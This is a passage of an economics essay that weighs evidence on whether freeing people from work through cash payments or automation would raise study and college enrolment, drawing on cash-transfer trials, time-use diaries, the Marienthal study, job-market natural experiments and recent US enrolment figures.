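The tribe also held each child's payments in trust, releasing them at 18 to those who had finished high school and at 21 to those who had not. This rewarded graduating, so the effect cannot be attributed entirely to unconditional payments. But the reward applied to rich and poor children alike, while the gains were concentrated among the poor, so parents' income probably mattered too.

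The American trial has so far found no similar effect. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2025) reports that the test scores and attendance of recipients' children hardly changed, and that those aged 16 or over were no more likely to go to college. Recipients got more money each month than a Cherokee couple did, but the payments lasted only three years, and the pandemic disrupted schools for part of that time. Many of the older children were only just reaching college age when the payments stopped, so an effect could still appear.

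### Families that won the lottery

Lottery wins come closest to an experiment in which families suddenly become rich. George Bulman and colleagues (2021), in *Parental Resources and College Attendance*, used American tax records to follow children whose parents had won a state lottery. Small wins barely changed how many went to college, but wins far above the cost of a degree raised attendance considerably. If college were only an investment, extra money should make no difference once a family could pay the fees. Bulman and colleagues concluded that families buy college partly as something to enjoy.

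This is some of the better evidence for the popular argument, since it suggests that people want more education as they get richer, even when they need it less. But the effect per dollar was small, and smaller still in poorer families. Winners' children may also have gone to college because people in their new social circle did, which would make the degree partly a positional good. In Sweden, where university is free, David Cesarini and colleagues found that parents' lottery wins had little effect on how well their children did at school.

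### Temporary or lasting, adults or children

The payments increased study most among children and teenagers. Most of the adults in the American and German trials already had jobs, and many had qualifications or families, so returning to education would often have disrupted settled lives. Trials on adults therefore probably understate how much people would study if they had grown up with a secure income. But most of the gains among the young came from finishing high school, often in poor families that had needed a teenager's wages. Ending poverty would produce that gain only once, and it doesn't follow that people who are already comfortable would keep studying more as they got richer.

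It is less clear how much the length of the payments matters. In standard theory, people spread a temporary windfall over the rest of their lives. A 30-year-old who expects to live another 50 years would treat $36,000 as an extra $720 a year, and would hardly change how much they worked. Recipients in Texas and Illinois instead spent nearly all the money as it came in, so their working hours may be a fair guide to the effects of a longer scheme. German recipients, however, saved more than the comparison group, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). The decision to take a degree is different, because it depends on having an income in the final year. American recipients also looked harder for work as the end of the payments approached.

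Lasting payments have so far been too small to live on. Alaska's oil dividend, which nearly all residents have received every year since 1982, came to $1,606 in 2019. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study in which the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held steady because residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs. A trial that pays a thousand people scattered across two states cannot detect such an effect.

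### Where the experiments stop

All recipients in these studies could still get a job, and a degree still led to better ones. If machines did all the work, students would give up no wages by studying, but they would also earn no more afterwards. We cannot tell from these experiments which of those two changes would affect study more. If robots did only manual work and a degree kept its value, study would probably rise more than it did in the experiments. The negative income tax experiments came closest to that case, and they also showed the clearest shift from work to school among young people.

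Most of the recipients' friends were still working. In the American diaries, recipients spent about as much time with friends and family as the comparison group did. The only difference that stood out was that they spent less time with their boss, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone who stops work while everyone else carries on has fewer people to go fishing or join a reading group with. Both would be easier if everyone were free, and Dauphin is the only one of these experiments that gives any idea which would spread faster.

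No one in these experiments lost a job because the work had disappeared. Recipients who stopped working chose to, and knew they might have to go back. Participants in the German trial were among the roughly two million people who volunteered for it. The money for all these schemes came from donors, governments or gamblers elsewhere, and recipients weren't taxed enough to cancel it out. Even if researchers paid a whole town enough to live on for life, which is possible in principle, its teenagers would still know that a degree could get them a well-paid job in the next town.

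## What people have done with time freed from work

The cash experiments gave a few thousand people a little more free time for a few years. Over the past century, whole populations have gained far more, and researchers can use time diaries, library registers and course records to study how people used it.

### Keynes's forecast and the record

Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, within 100 years. In 1931 British men worked about 2,500 hours a year, or 48 a week, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021). By 2011 they worked about 35 a week. After 80 of the 100 years, their week had fallen by about 13 of the 33 hours the forecast required, although output per person was already a little over five times its 1931 level, within the range Keynes predicted. American hours fell about as much, from roughly 2,300 a year per worker in 1929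 to 1,765 in 2019.

These figures leave out old age, which accounts for most of the new free time. Crafts estimated how many waking hours a 20-year-old British man could expect to spend outside paid work over the rest of his life. The total rose 58 per cent, from about 169,000 in 1931 to 268,000 in 2011. Crafts thinks this is more than Keynes would have expected, because experts in the 1930s did not foresee how much longer old people would live. Nearly 70 per cent of the extra hours come in retirement, which had become almost 12 years longer. Men with jobs kept working long weeks partly to save for those years.

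Not all of the extra time was leisure. As more wives took paid jobs, husbands did more at home, and by Crafts's central estimate a man's expected lifetime housework rose from about 12,000 hours to 44,000. Leisure alone rose by 42 per cent. (Nobody kept good diaries in 1931, so the housework figure for that year is an educated guess.)

Women's paid hours have risen as more women have taken jobs, roughly offsetting the fall in men's hours. In *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), the economists Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez report that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900 and average about the same today. The measure excludes housework.

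The people richer countries have freed from work are the young and the old. Gethin and Saez found that teenagers and people over 60 work much less in developed countries than in poor ones. Once they accounted for school attendance and pensions, a country's income no longer predicted how much these groups worked. Governments, rather than growth alone, freed them from work by providing schools and pensions.

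Teenagers are the one large group whose freed hours turned mainly into study. The law made them attend school, which was free and gave them teachers, classmates and a timetable. Pensioners got an income but no timetable. But even the growth of schooling was small when averaged over the whole population. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis, who reconstructed American time use from 1900 to 2005, found that it added less than two hours a week per person.

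### Lost hours in the Great Recession

The popular argument is about workers who lose their hours quickly, as many Americans did after 2007. Average paid work among people aged 18 to 65 fell from 32.9 hours a week in 2007 to 30.1 in 2010. In *Time Use during the Great Recession*, Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) studied where the time went using the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers phone people and ask them to list everything they did the day before.

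Housework had taken up less and less of Americans' week since the 1960s, and leisure had grown, so comparing diaries from before and after the crash would be misleading. That comparison assigns about 80 per cent of the lost work hours to leisure and almost none to housework. The three economists instead compared changes between states. If paid work fell by four hours a week in Nevada and one hour in Texas, for example, while sleep rose by 50 minutes in Nevada and 14 in Texas, the extra three hours of lost work in Nevada would go with 36 extra minutes of sleep, or 20 per cent. A nationwide trend affects both states equally, so it drops out of the comparison.

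*Time Use During the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) reports that about half the lost work hours went to leisure and about 30 per cent to work around the home. Their earlier working paper, *Time Use During Recessions* (2011), has a finer breakdown.

| Use of time | Share of lost work hours |
|---|---|
| Sleep | 21% |
| Television | 12% |
| Other leisure | 17% |
| Housework, shopping, repairs and care of other adults | 31% |
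| Child care | 6% |
| Education | 5% |
| Looking after one's own health | 5% |
| Civic and religious activity | 2% |
| Job search and odd jobs | 2% |

(The shares come to 101 because of rounding.)

Education, health and civic activity together took about 12 per cent of the freed time. The estimate of 5 per cent for education depends on the statistical controls and the period. With more controls, it is about 6 per cent for men and slightly below zero for women. It is 2 per cent for the recession itself, while the same method gives 18 per cent for 2003 to 2006, when paid hours were rising.

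Many people who lost hours in the recession were short of money and expected to go back to work, so they may have had little interest in starting a course. Laws that shorten hours for people who still have jobs are closer to what Russell wanted. Japan around 1990 and South Korea in the early 2000s cut the standard working week, which made long hours more expensive for employers. In *The Gift of Time*, Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh compared diaries from before and after these reforms and found that the freed hours went to leisure and personal care, while housework did not rise. Some study may have been counted as leisure, but the result gives no sign of a large increase in study.

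### How much study to expect

The recession shares give a rough idea of how much more Americans would study if paid work disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) puts work and related activities, such as commuting, at 3.32 hours a day in 2025, averaged over everyone aged 15 or over and all seven days of the week. Twelve per cent of that is 24 minutes, which is an upper limit on the working paper's main estimates because the share also covers time spent on doctors, churches and volunteering. At 5 per cent, the extra study would be 10 minutes a day, and at the recession's own 2 per cent it would be 4 minutes. Only the unusually high figure for 2003 to 2006 would give more than 24 minutes, at 36.

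An average of 24 minutes of study a day across roughly 280 million people could mean a large increase in the number of students. If a minority did all of it and each studied for 35 hours a week, they would make up 8 per cent of the population, or more than 20 million people, about as many as attend American colleges now. Even an average of 10 minutes a day would come to about 9 million full-time students. Most of the population, however, would be sleeping more, watching more television and doing more around the house.

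The calculation also extrapolates a long way, from diaries kept while the average working week fell by two or three hours to the loss of all 23. A spare half-hour in the evening is too short for much besides television. With every day free, a person could take a degree, but might also find it harder to get started.

### The time use of the young and the old

Retired people have already lost nearly all their paid work, and most still have an income, so the survey's age groups offer a second way to estimate what people would do. These are average hours a day in 2025:

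| Age | Work | Education | All leisure | Television | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19 | 0.71 | 3.45 | 5.66 | 1.48 | no reliable figure |
| 20 to 24 | 3.85 | 0.88 | 4.67 | 2.07 | 0.10 |
| 25 to 34 | 4.58 | 0.42 | 4.50 | 1.89 | 0.17 |
| 45 to 54 | 4.70 | 0.03 | 4.30 | 2.26 | 0.21 |
| 65 to 74 | 1.14 | 0.03 | 6.90 | 4.20 | 0.46 |
| 75 and over | 0.26 | about 0 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 0.62 |

People aged 65 to 74 work about three and a half hours less a day than those aged 45 to 54. They have 2.6 hours more leisure, and television accounts for 1.9 of those hours. They spend about half an hour more on their homes and 15 minutes more on reading. Both groups spend about two minutes a day on education.

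The Bureau's category is narrower than study, if study means deliberate learning, in a course or alone. It includes classes for a degree or for personal interest, online classes, homework and research. It excludes training at work and reading for pleasure, so a retired engineer's afternoon reading a history of Byzantium counts as leisure. Coders would probably also record watching a documentary as television and using a language app as computer use for leisure.

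The two-minute figure therefore understates how much older Americans study. But even if all their reading counted as study, including thrillers and the sports pages, people aged 65 to 74 would study for 29 minutes a day and watch television for more than four hours.

The Bureau interviewed only about 6,100 people in 2025, and the federal government shutdown stopped interviews from 1 October to 12 November, in the middle of the autumn term. An estimate as small as two minutes may depend on a few people who happened to have a class that day. The true figure could easily be one minute or four, but a small sample and six missing weeks could not have reduced an hour to two minutes.

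Today's 70-year-olds are less likely to have gone to university than people now in their thirties, so later generations may be keener to study when they retire. Comparing age groups at a single point in time cannot separate the effect of being old from the effect of having been young in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Marienthal

Marienthal was a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna that lived off a textile factory until it closed in 1929 and 1930. From November 1931 to May 1932, a team under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld studied how unemployment had changed the village. By then unemployment had affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. The researchers did not want to behave like reporters, so they handed out clothes, arranged medical care and ran classes, and took notes on what they saw.

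Before the closure, people in Marienthal had gone to dances and football matches, argued about politics and borrowed books from a workers' library. The classic account of the village is by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal*, which first appeared in German in 1933. It reports that the number of library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging borrowers and had recently taken over the books of a neighbouring village's library. The average reader borrowed 3.23 books in 1929 and 1.60 in 1931. (Jahoda and colleagues put the fall in loans down mainly to a loss of readers, which is hard to square with these numbers. If each reader borrowed half as many books, that alone would account for the whole fall.)

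One man told the researchers, "Since I have been out of work I hardly read at all." Newspapers also lost readers, and price cannot have been the main reason. The *Arbeiterzeitung*, the Social Democratic party's demanding daily paper, cost the unemployed only four groschen a copy, but its subscriptions fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27 per cent of its subscriptions. Political and singing clubs shrank even after they cut their fees to almost nothing. The clubs that kept their members or grew mostly offered some financial benefit, such as bicycle insurance or help with the cost of a cremation.

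In his own report, *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) called free time a "delusive gift". But these people were also extremely poor. Household incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages, and 70 per cent of the population ate meat at most once a week. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers by attitude and found that morale followed income:

| Attitude | Share of villagers | Average monthly income |
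|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still making plans | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned: just able to endure | 47% | 30 schillings |
| Broken: had given up | 39% | 23 schillings |

This link probably exists mainly because falling income wore people down. Most households lived on relief payments, which shrank the longer people were out of work, whatever their attitude. Lazarsfeld expected more people to break as their payments fell. Hopeful people may also have had more income because they looked harder for odd jobs.

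Marienthal was one village in an unusually deep slump, and Lazarsfeld later called parts of his team's method very naive. Librarians in American cities reported that lending rose sharply in the early 1930s, unlike in Marienthal. An unemployed man in Chicago still lived among people with jobs and had some hope of getting one, whereas almost everyone in Marienthal had lost the same employer.

The researchers' sewing class, however, was so popular with the women that the team could make keeping household accounts, which the women disliked, a condition of continuing it. The women had almost no money for clothes, so they had good reason to learn to sew. Although people in the village had stopped borrowing novels, the women were willing to take a course that led to something people needed.

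### Courses that adults can already take

Many adults in rich countries take courses, but mainly for work. A 2023 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that about 40 per cent of people aged 25 to 65 had taken part in organised learning in the previous year. Only about 8 per cent had studied for a formal qualification. Most of the rest had done short job training, often in subjects such as health and safety. Participation had stagnated or fallen in most countries over the previous decade.

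When the OECD asks people who wanted to learn more what stopped them, they most often cite a lack of time because of work or family. This supports the popular argument that more people would study if robots did most manual work, since robots could remove at least the first of these obstacles. But in the previous round of the survey, only about 11 per cent of adults had wanted to take a course and not managed it, while about half had neither taken one nor wanted to.

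Most adult learning is for a job, so some of it would disappear if the jobs did. A warehouse worker replaced by a robot no longer needs a forklift certificate. The total number of people taking courses could therefore fall even if more people studied out of interest.

Free online courses remove the obstacles of cost and travel. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), by the education researchers Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, analysed six years of online courses from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 5.6 million learners. About half the people who registered never opened the course material. In 2017–18, about 3 per cent of all participants finished, compared with 46 per cent of those who had paid for the chance to earn a certificate.

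The 3 per cent is less discouraging than it looks, because signing up takes seconds and many people only want to look around. In an earlier study of nine Harvard courses, Reich asked participants what they planned to do. Of those who intended to finish, 22 per cent earned a certificate, compared with 6 per cent of those who had come to browse, so most people who meant to finish still did not. Paying may have made people more determined, but the most determined students were probably also the most willing to pay. All these courses ran before AI tutors could help students who got stuck, and such help may raise completion rates. Someone who stops after three lectures on Roman law has still learned some Roman law, but this is far from the mass education and research that the popular argument predicts.

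Some people with free time do study together for no reward. The University of the Third Age began in Toulouse in 1973 and spread to Britain in the early 1980s. In the British version, retired people teach one another subjects that may include Latin, geology or the ukulele, with no entry requirements, examinations or degrees. Britain's branches have about 400,000 members, equal to about 3 per cent of the country's population aged 65 and over, though some members come mainly for the walks and lunches.

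Sweden has gone further with study circles, small groups that meet regularly to learn something without a formal teacher. The state subsidises them, and before the pandemic they attracted more than half a million people a year in a country of ten million. This total also overstates how many people study, because many of the circles are bands that meet to rehearse. Still, participation is much higher than in the British scheme. Swedes have had study circles for over a century, and someone who wants to join one can usually find a group that already has a room and a subsidy.

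### Poverty, age or the lack of a reward

Poverty and low spirits explain the behavior of people in Marienthal fairly well, but not that of American pensioners, most of whom have enough to live on, or of the adults in the cash experiments, who gained both money and time and hardly studied more. The explanation most favorable to the popular argument would be that poverty is the main obstacle to study, because a secure income would remove it.

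Age explains more. A 70-year-old has fewer years in which to use what a course teaches, and may have failing eyesight or a sick husband to look after. But time spent on education falls long before old age, from 3.45 hours a day in the late teens to 0.42 between 25 and 34 and 0.09 between 35 and 44, when most people are busy with jobs and children. The young have time to study because others support them, and the old have both time and an income. The popular argument is about people such as 35-year-olds with a secure income and no job, and the diaries contain no large group of them.

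A third possibility is that people lack a reward for studying. Most teenagers study because the law and the job market require it, most courses adults take are for work, and online students who pay for a certificate finish far more often than those who don't. If the reward has to be higher wages, full automation would remove it.

But the reward need not be large. Christopher Hsee, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues gave students 15 minutes in which they could either hand in a questionnaire nearby and wait, or walk to a more distant spot and back. They got a chocolate either way. When both places offered the same chocolate, most students stayed nearby. When the chocolates were different, most walked, though neither kind was much more popular. Those who walked were happier afterwards. People seem to dislike idleness but want a reason to be busy, and a weak one will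 do. An examination date may be enough to keep someone studying, and so may a regular meeting or a friend who would notice an absence, both of which the retired members of a Latin group have.

### Whether leisure has to be learned

In the *Politics*, Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves, which is perhaps the oldest statement of the idea that automation could free people from labour. But he did not think free people would automatically use their time well. He distinguished leisure, the time for activities worth doing for their own sake, from amusement, which is rest between bouts of work. He thought the Spartans were safe while at war but declined after winning an empire, because their lawgiver had trained them to fight and never taught them how to live in peace. He concluded that education should prepare people for leisure as well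 as work.

*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if automation frees people from work, those who already read will read more, but those who don't will not start. It expects the same of art, politics and philosophy, because the taste for such things forms early. It cites a long-running study in which attitudes to reading in late adolescence explained a third of the variation in how much people read forty years later. By this reasoning, it would be too late for adults who lose their jobs in the next twenty years to develop these tastes.

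The American diaries are consistent with this. People over 25 with a degree have about an hour less leisure a day than those who stopped at high school (4.60 hours against 5.68), yet they read for twice as long. They also spend more time on education, though only 11 minutes a day against 3. The diaries can't show whether schooling is the cause, because people who already like books are more likely to go to university, and a bookish home could lead to both the degree and the reading.

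The essay's claim that the window closes looks too strong. If adolescent attitudes explain a third of the variation in later reading, two-thirds comes from something else. Some people join a Latin group at 68 without having opened a Latin book since school, or ever. The writer runs an organisation that teaches classical dialogue, and so has an interest in concluding that people need such teaching, but admits that seminars would not suit everyone and counts choirs, sports leagues and volunteer fire brigades as equally good training.

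Most people may need some practice at a demanding activity, and other people to do it with, before they will choose it over television. If so, the order in which machines take over jobs matters, because robots that did only manual work would mostly free people without degrees, who now read and study least. Russell proposed educating people before giving them more leisure.

Recent trends go the other way, at least for reading. According to the essay, 61 per cent of Americans read a book for pleasure in 1992 and 48.5 per cent in 2022. Among 13-year-olds, the share who read for fun almost every day fell from 27 per cent in 2012 to 14 per cent in 2023. Some of these children may be learning from videos instead, which these surveys would not measure. Musk predicts that work will become optional between 2035 and 2045, when the 13-year-olds of 2023 will be 25 to 35.

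## What happens to enrolment when manual jobs disappear

Most people who study hope to earn more afterwards, so automation affects enrolment largely by changing pay. In economists' models, a person enrols if the later gain in earnings, plus the enjoyment of study, exceeds the fees plus the wages given up while studying. The enjoyment counts as negative for someone who dislikes studying.

In an invented example, a four-year degree would raise a school-leaver's lifetime earnings by $300,000. The degree costs $160,000, made up of $40,000 in fees and $120,000 in lost wages. The school-leaver finds lectures dull and would pay $20,000 to avoid them, which reduces the value of the degree to $280,000. That is still more than it costs, so the school-leaver enrols.

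If machines did all the work, students would give up no wages and gain no extra pay from a degree. If the state also covered the fees, the same person would be left with only their dislike of studying, valued at 20, and would not enrol. Someone who enjoyed studying even slightly would enrol.

The table gives the net benefit of enrolling for three people. When robots take manual jobs, the wages a student gives up fall by half, to 60, while the gain from a degree stays at 300.

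| Attitude to study | Today | Robots take manual jobs | Machines do all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it by 20 | +120 | +180 | −20 |
| Dislikes it by 150 | −10 | +50 | −150 |
| Enjoys it by 20 | +160 | +220 | +20 |

Automating manual work changes only the decision of the person with the strong dislike, and full automation reverses that change. Economists have learned most about people who are nearly undecided from natural experiments, which are events that change the circumstances of some people but not of similar others.

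The rule takes a stricter form in Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo (2018), *Housing Booms and Busts, Labor Market Opportunities, and College Attendance*. In its model, more able students dislike studying less, and the most able student is indifferent to it, so nobody enjoys it. Without wages, fees or a college wage premium, nobody in the model would have a reason to enrol. The assumption is reasonable for a choice between a job and a qualification, but it excludes people who enjoy studying, and the hopeful account depends on them.

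### Robots and community colleges

Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023) provide the closest test of the popular argument. In *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, they compared local labour markets across the United States. For every extra industrial robot in an area, four more people enrolled in college. The increase came from community colleges, which mainly offer two-year associate's degrees and shorter vocational courses. Graduates also shifted towards applied fields. In a summary of their research, Di Giacomo and Lerch said these fields included engineering, computer science and business, and that the new students were usually between 18 and 35.

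The earlier summary put the figure at five students per robot and stressed that robots were widening the pay gap between graduates and everyone else. The published version instead gives lower opportunity cost as the main cause, with a rising college wage premium playing a smaller part. This supports the popular argument, because losing manual jobs can then send people to college even if degrees do not become more valuable. But the degrees still had value, because the students were training for jobs that robots could not do.

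The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, so four extra students per robot would come to 480,000. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each robot reduced an area's employment by about six jobs, which would mean two extra students for every three jobs lost.

Few of those students can have been laid-off workers. In *The Effect of Job Displacement on College Enrollment*, Minaya, Moore and Scott-Clayton matched the records of employers, workers and public colleges in Ohio. Nearly 10 per cent of people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs later enrolled, but a comparison with similar workers who kept their jobs showed that only about 1 in 100 enrolled because of the layoff. Among manufacturing workers, the figure was 2.5 in 100.

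The most likely explanation is that most of the extra students were young people who would otherwise have gone into factories, as in the German counties where more school-leavers chose university as robots arrived. The two American estimates also overlap, since a school-leaver who goes to college full-time is also counted as not having a job. Even so, the gap between the Ohio results and those of the national robot study is wide enough to suspect that four students per robot is too high.

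### When manual jobs multiplied

Economists have more evidence on the opposite case, where good jobs for people without qualifications suddenly become available. If such jobs draw people out of education, losing them should send people back.

Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2005), in *Tight Labor Markets and the Demand for Education*, studied the coal counties of Kentucky and Pennsylvania. Coal prices jumped in the 1970s, after the oil embargo, and the industry slumped in the 1980s, partly because mining companies had automated. In 1970 more than two-thirds of miners had not finished high school. During the boom, men who had left school after tenth grade gained $3.85 an hour relative to similar men elsewhere, while men with a high school diploma gained $1.08. During the bust, the two groups' relative losses were $2.95 and $1.10.

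High school enrolment in coal counties fell during the boom and rose again during the bust, relative to neighbouring counties with little coal. Black and colleagues estimate that a lasting 10 per cent rise in the earnings of low-skilled workers could reduce enrolment by 5 to 7 per cent. The fall does not seem to be due to richer families moving their children to private schools, since enrolment for grades 5 to 8 was almost identical in counties with and without coal. The effect was clear in Kentucky and much weaker in Pennsylvania.

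Ordinary ups and downs in local earnings had no effect on enrolment. Black and colleagues had expected this, because one good year at the mine matters little to someone choosing between two forty-year careers. During the boom, however, miners could see companies opening new pits, so they had reason to think it would last.

Later booms had smaller effects. *Who Needs a Fracking Education?* (Cascio and Narayan, 2015, revised 2019) compared areas with more and less oil and gas in their shale across 14 American states. Fracking, which releases this fuel by pumping fluid into the rock at high pressure, created many jobs for men without diplomas. In the average area with shale, it raised the dropout rate of boys aged 17 and 18 by about 1.1 percentage points in 2011–15. Girls did not leave school in larger numbers, and few of the jobs went to women.

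Cascio and Narayan estimate that a 10 per cent rise in men's earnings reduced boys' enrolment by about 1.8 per cent, roughly a third of the effect in the coal counties. They think today's students respond less to pay than earlier ones did. They also found that fracking raised young men's earnings more than teenage boys'. The boys seem to have considered what they would earn in their twenties as well as what they could earn immediately.

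During the American housing boom of 2000 to 2006, prices and building surged much more in some cities than in others. Charles and colleagues used these differences to estimate the boom's effect on college attendance. They looked for sudden breaks in each city's house prices, which they attribute to speculation, to avoid picking up slower changes in the local economy. In a city with a one standard deviation larger boom (a fairly typical difference between cities), young people without any college education earned about 6 per cent more and were more likely to have a job. The share of 18- to 25-year-olds who had attended college was about one percentage point lower, from a base of 43 per cent for men and 51 per cent for women.

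The whole loss came from two-year colleges, and the share with bachelor's degrees did not change. Under the rule, a student choosing between two years of technical training and a building job faces a close decision, and a few thousand dollars can change it. Someone set on a bachelor's degree usually expects to gain much more from college, so a better building wage makes less difference. Charles and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the slowdown in American college attendance in those years to the boom.

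After the crash, new school-leavers enrolled at about the old rate, but most of those who had skipped college during the boom did not enrol later. Someone who had taken a building job at 18 was by then in their mid-twenties, with fewer working years to recover the cost of a degree and perhaps children to support. The loss of manual jobs seems to change the next generation's plans more than those of the workers themselves, which fits the results from Ohio.

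### What the new jobs require

The effect depends heavily on the kind of job, as Mexico's experience shows. Employment in its export industries tripled from about 900,000 in 1986 to 2.7 million in 2000, and more than 80 per cent of these workers had not finished high school. Young people could legally leave school and take a formal job at 16. In *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico*, Atkin (2012) compared those who turned 16 in a year when a factory opened nearby with slightly older or younger people in the same area. For every 25 new jobs, one student left school after grade 9 instead of continuing to grade 12.

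One student per 25 jobs is a modest effect, much closer to the Ohio figures than to two students for every three jobs. Atkin contrasts the factories with the computing and call-centre jobs that arrived in India. Those jobs required education by local standards, and several studies found they raised school enrolment.

These cases suggest that jobs draw people into or out of education depending on the qualifications employers want. Robots that removed Mexican factory jobs would probably keep some teenagers in school, while AI that removed Indian office jobs might have the opposite effect.

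### The second coal bust

Manual jobs can also disappear without raising college enrolment. Coal employment in Appalachia, the mountain region that includes eastern Kentucky and West Virginia, fell by more than half between 2011 and 2016, largely because fracking had made natural gas cheap. Krause (2025), in *Adjusting to the Energy Transition*, found no detectable change in college enrolment or in degrees and certificates completed in the areas that depended most on coal. Nor did students move from mining courses to other subjects. Government payments rose instead. In 2016, areas where the loss of coal jobs was one standard deviation larger received about $150 more per person, and the increase lasted until at least 2019.

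This is awkward for the popular argument, since the same region had sent more teenagers to high school after the 1980s bust. Both results can be true, because attending a free high school nearby is much easier than attending a college that charges fees and may be an hour's drive away. Krause suggests that distance, poor information and colleges' limited capacity held people back, though she doubts that a shortage of places was the whole problem, since students did not switch subjects either. Young people may also have left the region to study, which her data would miss, but she found no response even at two-year colleges, whose students rarely travel far.

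The payments were far too small to count as a basic income, and many were for medical care, so it would be wrong to attribute the lack of students to them. Having less pay to give up did not, on its own, get more people to study where they had little reason to think a local course would lead to a job.

### Child labour and the American high school

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, offer a more hopeful precedent in *Life after work* (2025). They point out that children in farming societies once worked from as young as five. Reapers, steel ploughs and factory machines made families richer, so parents no longer needed their children's wages. Countries then set up mass schooling and banned child labour, a change they call "ultimately enabled by economic forces". They expect automation to make adult work unnecessary in the same way. Their company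 would profit from that future, so the comparison deserves close examination.

At least four things moved children from work into school. The best data come from American high schools, where enrolment rose from 18 to 71 per cent of teenagers between 1910 and 1940, and the share who graduated rose from 9 to 51 per cent. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have spent much of their careers explaining this rise.

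Mechanisation had opposing effects on enrolment. It reduced the need for children on farms, as Mechanize says, but it also created factory jobs that teenagers could do. Goldin and Katz found that states with more manufacturing had lower high school completion rates in 1910 and smaller increases up to 1928. Black and colleagues cite this as a forerunner of their own result. Teenagers in industrial towns were in much the same position as Mexican sixteen-year-olds near a new factory. Those towns also had many recent immigrants, who often needed their children's wages, so factories may not account for the whole difference.

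Rising returns to schooling gave families a reason to send teenagers to school. Employers in offices, shops and the more technical industries wanted workers who could type, keep accounts or read blueprints. Goldin and Katz estimated from Iowa's 1915 census that each year of high school raised a young man's earnings by more than 10 per cent.

Public funding removed the fees. Local districts taxed property to build high schools, so households without children helped pay for them. Schools spread fastest in prosperous farming states and small towns, where taxpayers knew the families who would benefit.

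School-leaving and child labour laws contributed little to the rise in high school enrolment between 1910 and 1939. Goldin and Katz compared states that tightened these laws at different times and concluded that the laws could account for at most 5 to 6 per cent of the rise.

American teenagers gave up less in wages than before by staying in school, paid no fees and could expect better pay afterwards. Under full automation, students would have no wages to give up, and governments could keep teaching free. But automation would also end the prospect of better pay, which helped persuade families to send their children to school and voters to build the schools.

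The comparison with child labour is stronger as evidence that people work less once they can afford to. Mechanize claims little more than that. Barnett and colleagues mention education as one possible use of free time, along with games, puzzles, company and travel. Other people have turned the history of child labour into a prediction of mass study. Children also had parents and teachers to decide how they spent the day, while a 35-year-old former driver would have to decide alone.

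### Enrolment in 2025 and 2026

American college enrolment has changed little so far, although AI can now do much of the work once given to new graduates. The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects records from nearly all American colleges, counted 18.6 million students in spring 2026 (*Final Spring Enrollment Trends*, 2026). The table shows the change from a year earlier.

| Term | All students | Undergraduates | Community colleges |
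|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, preliminary | +2% | +2.4% | +4% |
| Autumn 2025, final | +1.0% | +1.2% | +3.0% |
| Spring 2026, final | +1.0% | +1.3% | +3.1% |
| Autumn 2026, preliminary | +0.2% | +0.6% | the only type of college to grow |

The Clearinghouse first reported that enrolment grew 2 per cent in autumn 2025, but its final figures, published in January 2026, put the growth at 1 per cent. The newest figures, in *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), may also change, though the Clearinghouse has since refined its method. It will publish the final count in January 2027.

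Enrolment shows signs of shifting towards the skilled trades. The Washington Times (2025) reported preliminary figures for autumn 2025 showing growth of 6.6 per cent for trade certificates, 3.1 per cent for associate degrees and 1.2 per cent for bachelor's degrees. However, faster growth in a smaller programme can still mean fewer additional students. In round numbers, 6.6 per cent of a million students is 66,000, while 1.2 per cent of nine million is 108,000.

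The Clearinghouse's *Higher Ed Enrollment Continues Its Comeback After Pandemic-Era Dip* (2025) reports that, within universities, computer science lost students that autumn while business and health gained them. One would expect AI to affect computer science first, since software development was among the occupations in which young people's employment had fallen most. Master's enrolment fell by 1.3 per cent in spring 2026 and fell sharply again that autumn. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide* (2026) links the recent changes to uncertainty about AI in technology jobs, but also to the cost of study and new limits on federal loans to graduate students.

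AI is probably a minor cause of the growth in vocational courses. Community colleges lost many students in the pandemic and have been recovering since, and certificates appeal to people who worry about debt. The Washington Times reported that 2025 was the third year in a row that community colleges and trade programmes led enrolment gains. The number of Americans finishing high school was also due to peak in about 2025, which would slow enrolment with or without AI. Palmer and Knott (2026) reported that undergraduate enrolment was growing more slowly in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*.

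Barshay (2026) reports in *Americans may have soured on college* that opinions of college have worsened a great deal but behaviour has hardly changed. One possible reason is that AI reduces what a new graduate can expect to earn and also makes it harder for an eighteen-year-old to get a first job in an office or a call centre, so both sides of the rule's comparison fall. Students may also be slow to react, because they judge what a degree is worth from people who graduated ten years ago.

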